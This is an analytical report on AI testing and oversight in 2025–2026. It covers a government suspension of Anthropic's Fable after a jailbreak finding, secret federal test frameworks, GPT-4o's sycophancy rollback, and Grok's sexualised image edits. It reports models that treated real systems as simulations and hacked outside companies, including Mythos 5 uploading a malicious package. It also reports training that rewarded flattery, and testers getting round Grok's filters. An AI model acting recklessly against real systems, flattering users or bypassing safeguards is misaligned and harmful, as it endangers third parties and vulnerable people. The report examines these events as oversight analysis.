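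If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no additional capability. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how little work they require, and how easily others could discover them. The Amazon finding would score very low on the first. Anthropic was defending its own product, but other researchers could repeat the comparison with commercially available models.

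Officials still had reason to worry. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so a broader bypass could have given millions of people a model skilled at writing exploits. AISI had already got past some of the filters, and on the first evening nobody could be sure how broadly the Amazon finding would apply. A short suspension would have been a reasonable precaution.

A ban on foreigners was a poor way to restrict the release. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American criminals could have kept using Fable while foreign hospitals and banks lost it. The order also took Mythos 5 away from cyber defenders, whom nobody suspected of misuse. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to some US organisations, but Glasswing's foreign partners still had to wait. They could use Anthropic's older models, which the order didn't cover.

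Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. The new filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, which hindered developers who had never tried to misuse the model.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old filters and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". US officials had also helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The government and Anthropic apparently hadn't agreed in advance which findings would be serious enough to stop a release.

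Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested a political motive, because the administration had been feuding with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. No direct evidence supports this suspicion. Two weeks after the order, the government also restricted an OpenAI model, so a grudge against one company is a less complete explanation.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

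OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted the release under pressure from the administration. OpenAI called the restricted release the best route to a wider one, but objected to making government vetting permanent.

The White House finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the framework consists of cybersecurity assessments meant to take place before a model's wider release. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

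Conner's questions include which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a participating company can still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal for testing because, if the answer is no, developers could lose AISI as a tester. AISI found a weakness in Fable's filters that other testers had missed.

Some secrecy may be justified. Foreign states could learn from a published test which hacking skills worry American officials most, and a developer could train its model to pass it. Companies may also share more about their unreleased products if they know the details will stay private.

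These arguments apply to the test questions and results, but they are much weaker for the rules about which models need testing, who decides, how long the process takes, and how a company can appeal. Publishing those rules doesn't require revealing the test questions. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in statute.

Without published rules, a developer can't plan a launch, and customers can't tell whether a model they depend on will still be available next week. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in one company after another. No one can check whether officials treat rival companies alike, so suspicions like Transformer's are hard to confirm or dismiss.

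Critics with different politics doubt that the system is voluntary. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June, citing both Fable and GPT-5.6. A company may formally be free to decline a test, but since June it has known that the government can withdraw its product.

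### Two kinds of access by November

OpenAI later restricted another model, Astra, after finding it too capable. On 1 September, the company announced that Astra had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the model would soon go on general release, with its most powerful hacking abilities initially limited to trusted testers.

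Anthropic kept its own division when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Security organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, much as biomedical researchers can. Restricted access began in April as an emergency measure for about 50 partners, and by November it had become a standing arrangement.

The boundary is already moving. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives these scores for two hacking tests:

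| Model | Simulated attack scenarios | Rediscovering known flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | 89.6% |
| Opus 5.5 without safeguards | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | 78.3% |

With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, outscored the previous restricted model. A developer that restricted only its top model would soon be selling similar abilities in the next model down. Anthropic's verification programme now also covers the advanced hacking abilities of Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5.

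Defenders therefore have only a short head start. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell the defences they recommend, but how quickly Opus caught up supports their warning that time is short.

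### Tests that broke into real companies

The letter followed a summer in which the tests had done harm. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI acknowledged in an August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that its testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models broke into real outside systems. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers could have downloaded it.

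Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though the company found no attempt to hide what they had done. The system card for Mythos 5 had already reported in June that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Testers routinely tell models that nothing is real, which may make such behavior more likely.

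Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. Four leading developers had therefore made the same kind of mistake within a few months. A capability test has to be realistic to be informative, but a realistic hacking test becomes an attack if the barrier meant to contain it is faulty. The companies whose systems were entered had never agreed to take part.

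Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more information about the models companies use internally. To their credit, the developers disclosed these incidents, but outsiders can't know how many others they kept to themselves. The federal framework is secret, so it's also unclear whether it requires developers to isolate their test systems.

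### Weaknesses that two companies kept secret

In July, Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) could describe them openly because neither affected any system in use.

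On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found, while testing unreleased models, weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Before the announcement, they told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose.

Both companies wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

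Secrecy hurts defenders less here than it would have with wolfSSL. That library's maintainers needed to know exactly where the flaw was to repair it, but a bank can switch to post-quantum cryptography without learning how the old kind fails. Without those details, though, the bank can't tell which of its systems are most exposed, so it may spend months replacing the wrong ones first.

Official warnings made the danger harder to judge. The Rupture Brief's newsletter report *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both may be true, since a threat can be serious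 without being immediate, but people without the details could not check. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings rattled markets.

The New York Times reported, in a story that Digg summarised in December, that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies' statement announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is a strong reason to continue testing, since the weaknesses existed before anyone found them, but a weaker reason to let two companies and one government decide alone who should hear about the results.

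Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards so that their models won't help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Cryptographers will probably run into these safeguards often, because they test whether a system can be trusted by trying to break it.

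## Clinicians and ChatGPT users in distress

Unlike a cryptographer whose question is blocked by a filter, a person whose chatbot agrees with a delusion may not notice anything wrong, and may even rate the answer highly. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update with this kind of fault, although some of its testers had doubts about the update. That October, the company reported that clinicians had helped it define bad answers to people in distress, and that it had trained ChatGPT to give fewer of them.

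### How a flattering update passed its tests

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

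OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce answers that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked helpful on its own, together weakened the main score that had limited sycophancy.

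Automated tests of the new version generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that these users preferred the new version and were more likely to return daily. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which measure the user approval that OpenAI had partly trained the model to win.

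Experienced model designers at OpenAI, who are not clinicians, also hold long conversations with each new model, which staff call a "vibe check". Some of them reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. It matters whether staff had identified sycophancy as the problem, because managers can overrule a vague concern more easily than a specific one.

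OpenAI released the update anyway, because the users who tried it had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call".

The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked for harm by malicious users. Someone who wants reassurance about a terrible idea isn't malicious, so a flattering answer could pass all the tests. Only the designers' impressions pointed to the problem, and they couldn't stop a release.

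### The rollback and the new rules

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users quickly complained about absurd praise, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. That night, staff changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced the worst of the behavior. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The previous version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, including that one. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. So the rollback removed the most obvious flattery, but ChatGPT still agreed too readily with some users through the spring and summer.

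In its account of the failure, OpenAI promised to treat deception, personality problems and similar issues as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, let some volunteers try models earlier, and publish the known limitations of smaller updates. It didn't give the testers a veto, so managers could still overrule them.

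Testing for sycophancy had been possible for years, as Anthropic had developed a test in 2022. Some of OpenAI's own staff had worried about vulnerable users since 2020, when the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested how the company's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

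OpenAI had also seen signs of attachment among its testers. In 2024, outside red-teamers trying a more humanlike voice mode thanked the chatbot more often and told it they would miss it when testing ended. OpenAI and MIT then surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though lonely people may also use it more.

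### What the clinicians did

In April, the testers had no figure to weigh against the good A/B results. The clinicians' work gave OpenAI one for answers to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part, drawn from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries.

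Each of the 170 clinicians did at least one of several jobs, such as writing ideal answers, rating the model's real answers or giving general advice, so not all of them judged the model. OpenAI wrote guides to desired and undesired behavior, and outside experts reviewed its definitions. Under these guides, ChatGPT should avoid affirming baseless beliefs that may be connected with distress, notice indirect signs that someone may be suicidal, and support users' relationships with other people. Answers that fall short of this standard are undesired.

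Psychiatrists and psychologists then rated more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. The newsletter Platformer pointed out that they disagreed on as many as 29% of judgements.

Even that level of agreement is partly luck. If two clinicians each reject half of the answers at random, they will still agree half the time. A common correction for chance is:

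κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement was 50%, OpenAI's figures give a κ between 0.42 and 0.54, so the clinicians agreed about as much as the raters in the STAR study did. OpenAI hasn't published the share of answers each clinician rejected, so chance agreement could be higher and the true κ lower.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how reasonable clinicians might differ. A frightened user believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model replies that no aircraft can do this, suggests ways to calm down, and recommends contacting a professional, a friend or a crisis line. It then invites the user to keep talking. One clinician might welcome that invitation because it avoids leaving the user alone. Another might worry that someone who is losing touch with reality needs less time with a chatbot.

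This work came after release, when ChatGPT had been public for nearly three years and GPT-5 had been its default model since August 2025. OpenAI deployed the improved version on 3 October and published the results on 27 October. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models, so the clinicians' standards could affect those models before release.

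### What fell by 65% to 80%

OpenAI's main claim was that undesired answers had fallen by an estimated 65% to 80% in production traffic, meaning real use. The clinicians' ratings and the automated tests produced different figures, against different baselines.

| Subject of the conversation | Clinicians: undesired answers compared with GPT-4o | Automated test: acceptable answers, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | Production: estimated change since August GPT-5 |
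|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 39% fewer | 27% to 92% | 65% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% fewer | 77% to 91% | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% fewer | 50% to 97% | About 80% fewer |

In the hardest conversations about psychosis, the clinicians still found 61 undesired answers from the new model for every 100 from GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't state whether the clinicians knew which model wrote each answer. If they did, they may have expected the newer model to do better.

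Language models graded the automated tests, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model will usually do better on such cases even if it is no better overall, because some of the old model's failures were due to chance. A rise from 27% to 92% seems too large for this effect alone to explain, but it probably exaggerates the improvement.

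OpenAI also used its guides both to train the model and to track its performance. As with the thumbs-up ratings in April, the model could learn to score well on them without serving people any better. The guides are a much better target than users' approval because clinicians helped write and check them, but a model could follow them perfectly and still fail a person whose problem they don't describe.

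The production estimate comes from real conversations instead of staged ones, so it is closer to what users experienced. But only OpenAI could measure it, and it gave no error range or underlying rate. A 65% fall might mean that bad answers went from 20 in 100 to 7, or from 2 to 0.7. The self-harm figure reflects both the new model and other safeguards that OpenAI added at the same time.

These conversations are hard to find because they are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, false alarms may outnumber real cases, as with the filters for hacking requests. A small change in the detection method can also noticeably alter the results, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improve.

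These figures all measure ChatGPT's answers, not whether users became healthier. ChatGPT may recommend a crisis line to someone who ignores the advice. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025. OpenAI hasn't reported how many of them sought help.

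### What outsiders found

Researchers outside OpenAI confirmed that the August version had problems. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of ChatGPT on 28 and 29 August 2025. The researchers gave each version 79 messages with signs of psychosis and 79 similar but neutral ones. Clinicians rated the answers without knowing which version had produced them. According to JAMA Network's summary of the study, published under the same title, all three versions often responded inappropriately to the psychotic messages, though paid GPT-5 did better than the free product.

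Other tests support the claim that newer models improved on GPT-4o. In October, a Stanford team and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But the psychiatrist Nina Vasan, whose laboratory worked on the study, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 missed harmful patterns in long conversations. OpenAI had estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in them.

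Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues examined that weakness in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026). In November and December 2025, they sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The imaginary user was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and gradually became psychotic. The AI itself became part of his delusions. Four psychology students rated the answers using criteria that a clinical psychologist had written. These are some of the results:

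| Model | First day it described a possible clinical problem | Days it advised the user to limit or stop chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

GPT-5.1 Instant first identified the problem 15 days before GPT-4o did, but didn't do so consistently until day 21, only four days ahead of the older model. GPT-5.1 Instant comforted the user and offered to help, but never suggested a break from the chatbot. Sterna and colleagues consider this a failure to protect him. They also criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for treating him as a patient too early and withdrawing. Each model was tested in only one conversation, and the user's messages didn't change in response to its answers, so the exact days matter less than the large differences between models.

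None of these studies compared the August and October versions on the same cases. They support the direction of the change but can't confirm that undesired answers fell by 65% to 80% in production.

### Whether later models kept the gain

OpenAI applied its new tests to GPT-5.1 before releasing it in November 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the Instant version did slightly worse than the October model on mental health and emotional reliance, but better than the August one. Early measurements among users suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, but they covered too few conversations for OpenAI to be confident of either.

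Commercial pressure had also returned. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, in a message that linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Some users had complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. A model warm enough to satisfy them may also encourage more people to depend on it.

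The software developer Simon Willison criticised OpenAI for revealing very little about what its tests contained. In September 2026, the company published an open benchmark that it had developed with more than 80 licensed experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). Outsiders can use it to compare models, but they still can't check OpenAI's figures for real traffic.

Clinicians also advised OpenAI on a feature that writes short notes about serious risks in a conversation. ChatGPT can consult these notes in later conversations if the user asks for something that would otherwise look harmless. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe answers in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. Taken at face value, this means ChatGPT had answered safely at most two-thirds of the time before the change, because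 a higher rate couldn't rise by half, so the earlier claim of over 95% reliability must have come from an easier test.

In August 2026, OpenAI had conflicting test results before a release, as it had in April 2025, but this time the warning came from an automated test. *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on simulated conversations about self-harm, with the share of messages that broke OpenAI's rules rising from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model because it had seen no increase in bad answers during online trials with users, and promised to investigate why the two results differed.

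The decision was easier to defend than the April 2025 decision. This time OpenAI had checked for harmful answers instead of relying on users' approval, and the model still scored better than the versions in use before June. But harmful answers are rare, and OpenAI had acknowledged with GPT-5.1 that small online trials measure them imprecisely, so this trial could have missed an increase. OpenAI had promised fifteen months earlier to take such warnings more seriously, but it again let a reassuring user trial outweigh a warning.

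A test that scores only a chatbot's replies would miss failures in the rest of the product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 with a feature that notifies parents about dangerous conversations. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alert arrived.

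### Patients, families and courts

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His conversations began before the April update, so the update can't account for all of the harm.

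Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. Remember Who Did What, a Japanese incident tracker, summarises an Associated Press report on them. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that eight US states sued the company in October 2026 over risks to vulnerable users. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three more suits that month. These are allegations, but internal documents that emerge in court could show how specific the testers' warnings were.

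Medical records show users' health more directly. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at an American medical centre. They found 28 whose psychosis had apparently worsened through chatbot use, 17 of them in their first psychotic episode. In 24 of the 28 cases, staff recorded the chatbot use after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. This fits the concern about that model, but chatbots were also becoming more popular, and doctors may have started asking about them more often.

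Bergson and colleagues didn't compare patients before and after OpenAI's October update, and 28 cases would be too few to detect a modest improvement. They call for studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs. Some researchers already use donated logs, according to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with recent mental health concerns. Most tests of chatbots' behavior still use invented cases or simulated users.

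## Grok, sexual images and the law on testing

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X had Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, edit photographs of women and children to undress them. Grok posted the images publicly, so outsiders could count them, whereas people in crisis usually talk to a chatbot in private.

### How the editor reached X

The fullest timeline is in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of a privacy investigation into both companies. Grok began generating images in August 2024. From about April 2025, X users could ask the @Grok account, which replies in public, to edit a picture. In July, xAI installed a new model, Grok Imagine, that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable. A "Spicy Mode" for sexual content followed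 in August, according to TechSpot.

On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. The button opened Grok's website, where users could alter the picture and post it back to X. When users instead asked @Grok to alter a picture, the result appeared in the same thread, where the person in the photograph and everyone else could see it.

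The companies say they noticed the misuse on 28 December. The Canadian timeline records an apology from @Grok that day for an image of two young girls. But Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reports that Grok generated the apology at a user's request, and that xAI itself stayed silent for days.

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. A New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

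### What xAI had assessed

xAI doesn't appear to have published any test of how its editor handled photographs of real people. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their risks, and X has produced three annual reports. None of them mentioned Grok as a possible risk, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. One report rated the spread of child abuse images on X a "low risk item".

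A company can run a test without publishing it, but the Canadian investigation partly shows what happened in private. Both companies had written privacy impact assessments. X's assessment covered an older image model, and X didn't add Grok Imagine to it until March 2026, after the scandal.

xAI's assessment covered Grok in general and identified the danger, noting that someone could generate realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. But it rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk and didn't consider that large numbers of people might make them. One of its protections was a limit on how much people could use Grok without logging in, since abusers might be more careful if xAI could trace them to an account. On X, people made their requests from their own accounts, in public.

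xAI also saw no need to assess @Grok separately, because the account was only "an alternative means of access" to existing features. The commissioner disagreed, since an image on Grok's website stays private unless the user shares it, whereas @Grok published its images automatically.

These assessments were done on paper. X said it had also carried out a security assessment when it integrated Grok, and xAI told the commissioner it was exploring ways to expand its "pre-release evaluations", which suggests that it already ran some. Whatever testing xAI did failed to prevent a use that its own staff had partly foreseen. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which would have left little time for red-teaming.

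### How many images

The Times team, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, a campaigning research group) and the nonprofit AI Forensics each examined samples of what @Grok had posted. AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on 5 January.

| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
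| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000 | Over 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | People in minimal attire |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million | None given |

The Times team used one AI model to find images of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. It multiplied the resulting share by the number of images posted (0.41 × 4.4 million = 1.8 million). CCDH did the same, but with a slightly longer period, a total of 4.6 million images and a broader definition, so the two estimates don't conflict.

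CCDH's best-known figure is its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. It rests on 101 images in the sample:

(101 / 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

With a count that small, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 child abuse images, which treats an estimate as a minimum and a researcher's label as a legal finding. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH also cautioned that it hadn't examined the original photographs or the requests, or determined whether anyone had consented, so some of the adults may have been editing pictures of themselves.

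All three samples leave out images that people made privately on Grok's website and app. The Canadian commissioner asked xAI for a breakdown of harmful images made there, and xAI said it had no reliable way to produce one.

### What other testers would have tried

Many of the images showed people in swimwear, and a nudity filter may let such images through. xAI's rules prohibited showing real people "in a pornographic manner", and some of its filters searched for particular words, such as "child". A tester who checked only for pornography could have approved the image editor.

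A woman who had been targeted by image abuse would probably have started with an ordinary holiday photo and asked whether a stranger could alter it without her knowledge. She would also have seen why it mattered that the altered image appeared under her own post. Some images were meant to degrade people in ways that had little to do with nudity. For example, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that Grok added a swastika bikini to a photo of a Holocaust survivor.

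Child-protection specialists know which kinds of pictures abusers start from. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes how someone had Grok alter a girl's "before-school selfie" to show her in a bikini. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that three teenagers allege in a Tennessee lawsuit that abusers used school yearbook and homecoming photos. These cases closely resemble the example of the student with the classmate's photo, which is an obvious threat model for any image editor.

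Platform moderators could have asked how many altered pictures X's staff could review in an hour, and whether deleting a post also removed the picture. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on 15 January, a week after the first restrictions.

In a standard test of an image generator, testers send it written requests and score the pictures. Such a test can miss this harm, which requires a photograph of someone who hasn't agreed to its use. xAI's competitors had evidently considered the harm. When Reuters journalists later gave the same requests to systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all of them refused, according to the security company Malwarebytes. Before launch, a team at xAI could have run that comparison in an afternoon, using photographs of consenting colleagues.

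### What the restrictions changed

On 8 January, X limited image generation through @Grok to paying users, and xAI blocked the account from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes. The companies say they extended these blocks to the rest of Grok on 14 January.

*AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that the share of the public @Grok account's images showing people in minimal attire fell quickly, from around half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The account also produced fewer images overall, so the drop in harmful images was larger than the percentages suggest.

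AI Forensics found that Grok's website and app would produce far more explicit images than @Grok did, including full nudity. On 19 January, five days after the companies say they had extended the blocks, it was still finding Grok images of people who appeared to be minors. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the restrictions didn't cover the website or app at all. The blocks were either missing or so ineffective that outsiders couldn't detect them.

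Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok after the restrictions, often telling it that the person in the photograph was vulnerable or hadn't consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second. With so few requests, the fall between rounds could be due to chance. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* reports that analysts found two ways past the safeguards in 15 minutes on 9 January.

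In March, X told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The commissioner replied that it was unclear what number had been halved. xAI supplied no figures for the website and app. It later barred non-paying users from Grok's main image tool on both and improved its detection of requests to alter clothing.

In June, the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). This shows that xAI hadn't removed all such images from its site, but it's weaker evidence about the filters, since some of the images may have been old.

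### What regulators have found

Canada's privacy commissioner is the only main investigator to have reached findings. He concluded in June that both companies had broken privacy law by using people's images without valid consent, and that they had released the editor without properly assessing its risks. The companies disagreed and argued that users were mainly responsible for what they made.

The commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could demonstrate that its safeguards worked. The companies refused, and he can't issue orders. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, they did promise quarterly reports and independent audits. If the audits include the statistics he requested on how well the safeguards work, they will provide some of the information that xAI did not provide at launch.

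Britain's Ofcom opened a case against X on 12 January. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided in February that xAI fell outside its jurisdiction, and announced an audit of X and Grok using its own accounts and devices. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a case page last updated in October, lists the case as open. Ofcom has narrowed the case to illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent.

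The European Commission's case is more directly about work before release. Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* explains that one question is whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before it deployed Grok's features. The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

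In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They allege that the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. If they are right, better testing would have changed little, because xAI would have known what the editor could do and released it anyway.

### When a successful test is a crime

Testers who check whether a model can produce sexual images of children risk breaking the law. British law treats a realistic computer-generated image of this kind much like a photograph, and wanting to make a model safer is not a general defence to creating such an image.

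The law explains little of what went wrong with Grok, though. Only 101 of the 12,995 sexualised images in CCDH's sample, or 0.8%, appeared to show children. xAI could have found the problem behind the other 99% by testing the image editor on photographs of consenting adults. Seeing it undress any adult on request should have made the company worry about children too.

The legal risk matters more to a developer that has already dealt with the adult images and wants to know whether its protections for children work. In November 2025, a few weeks before the scandal, the British government proposed authorising AI developers and child-safety organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce sexual images of children. The plan also covered protections against extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government said it would bring in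 experts to design the conditions for testing, including secure handling of any illegal material and support for testers exposed to it.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since given ministers the power to permit such testing. An academic or freelance red-teamer who tests without that permission runs the same risk as before.

Authorised testing is also voluntary for the developer unless another law requires it, so a company that doesn't want to know what its model can do can choose not to test it. And British authorisation can't protect a tester in California, where xAI has much of its staff.

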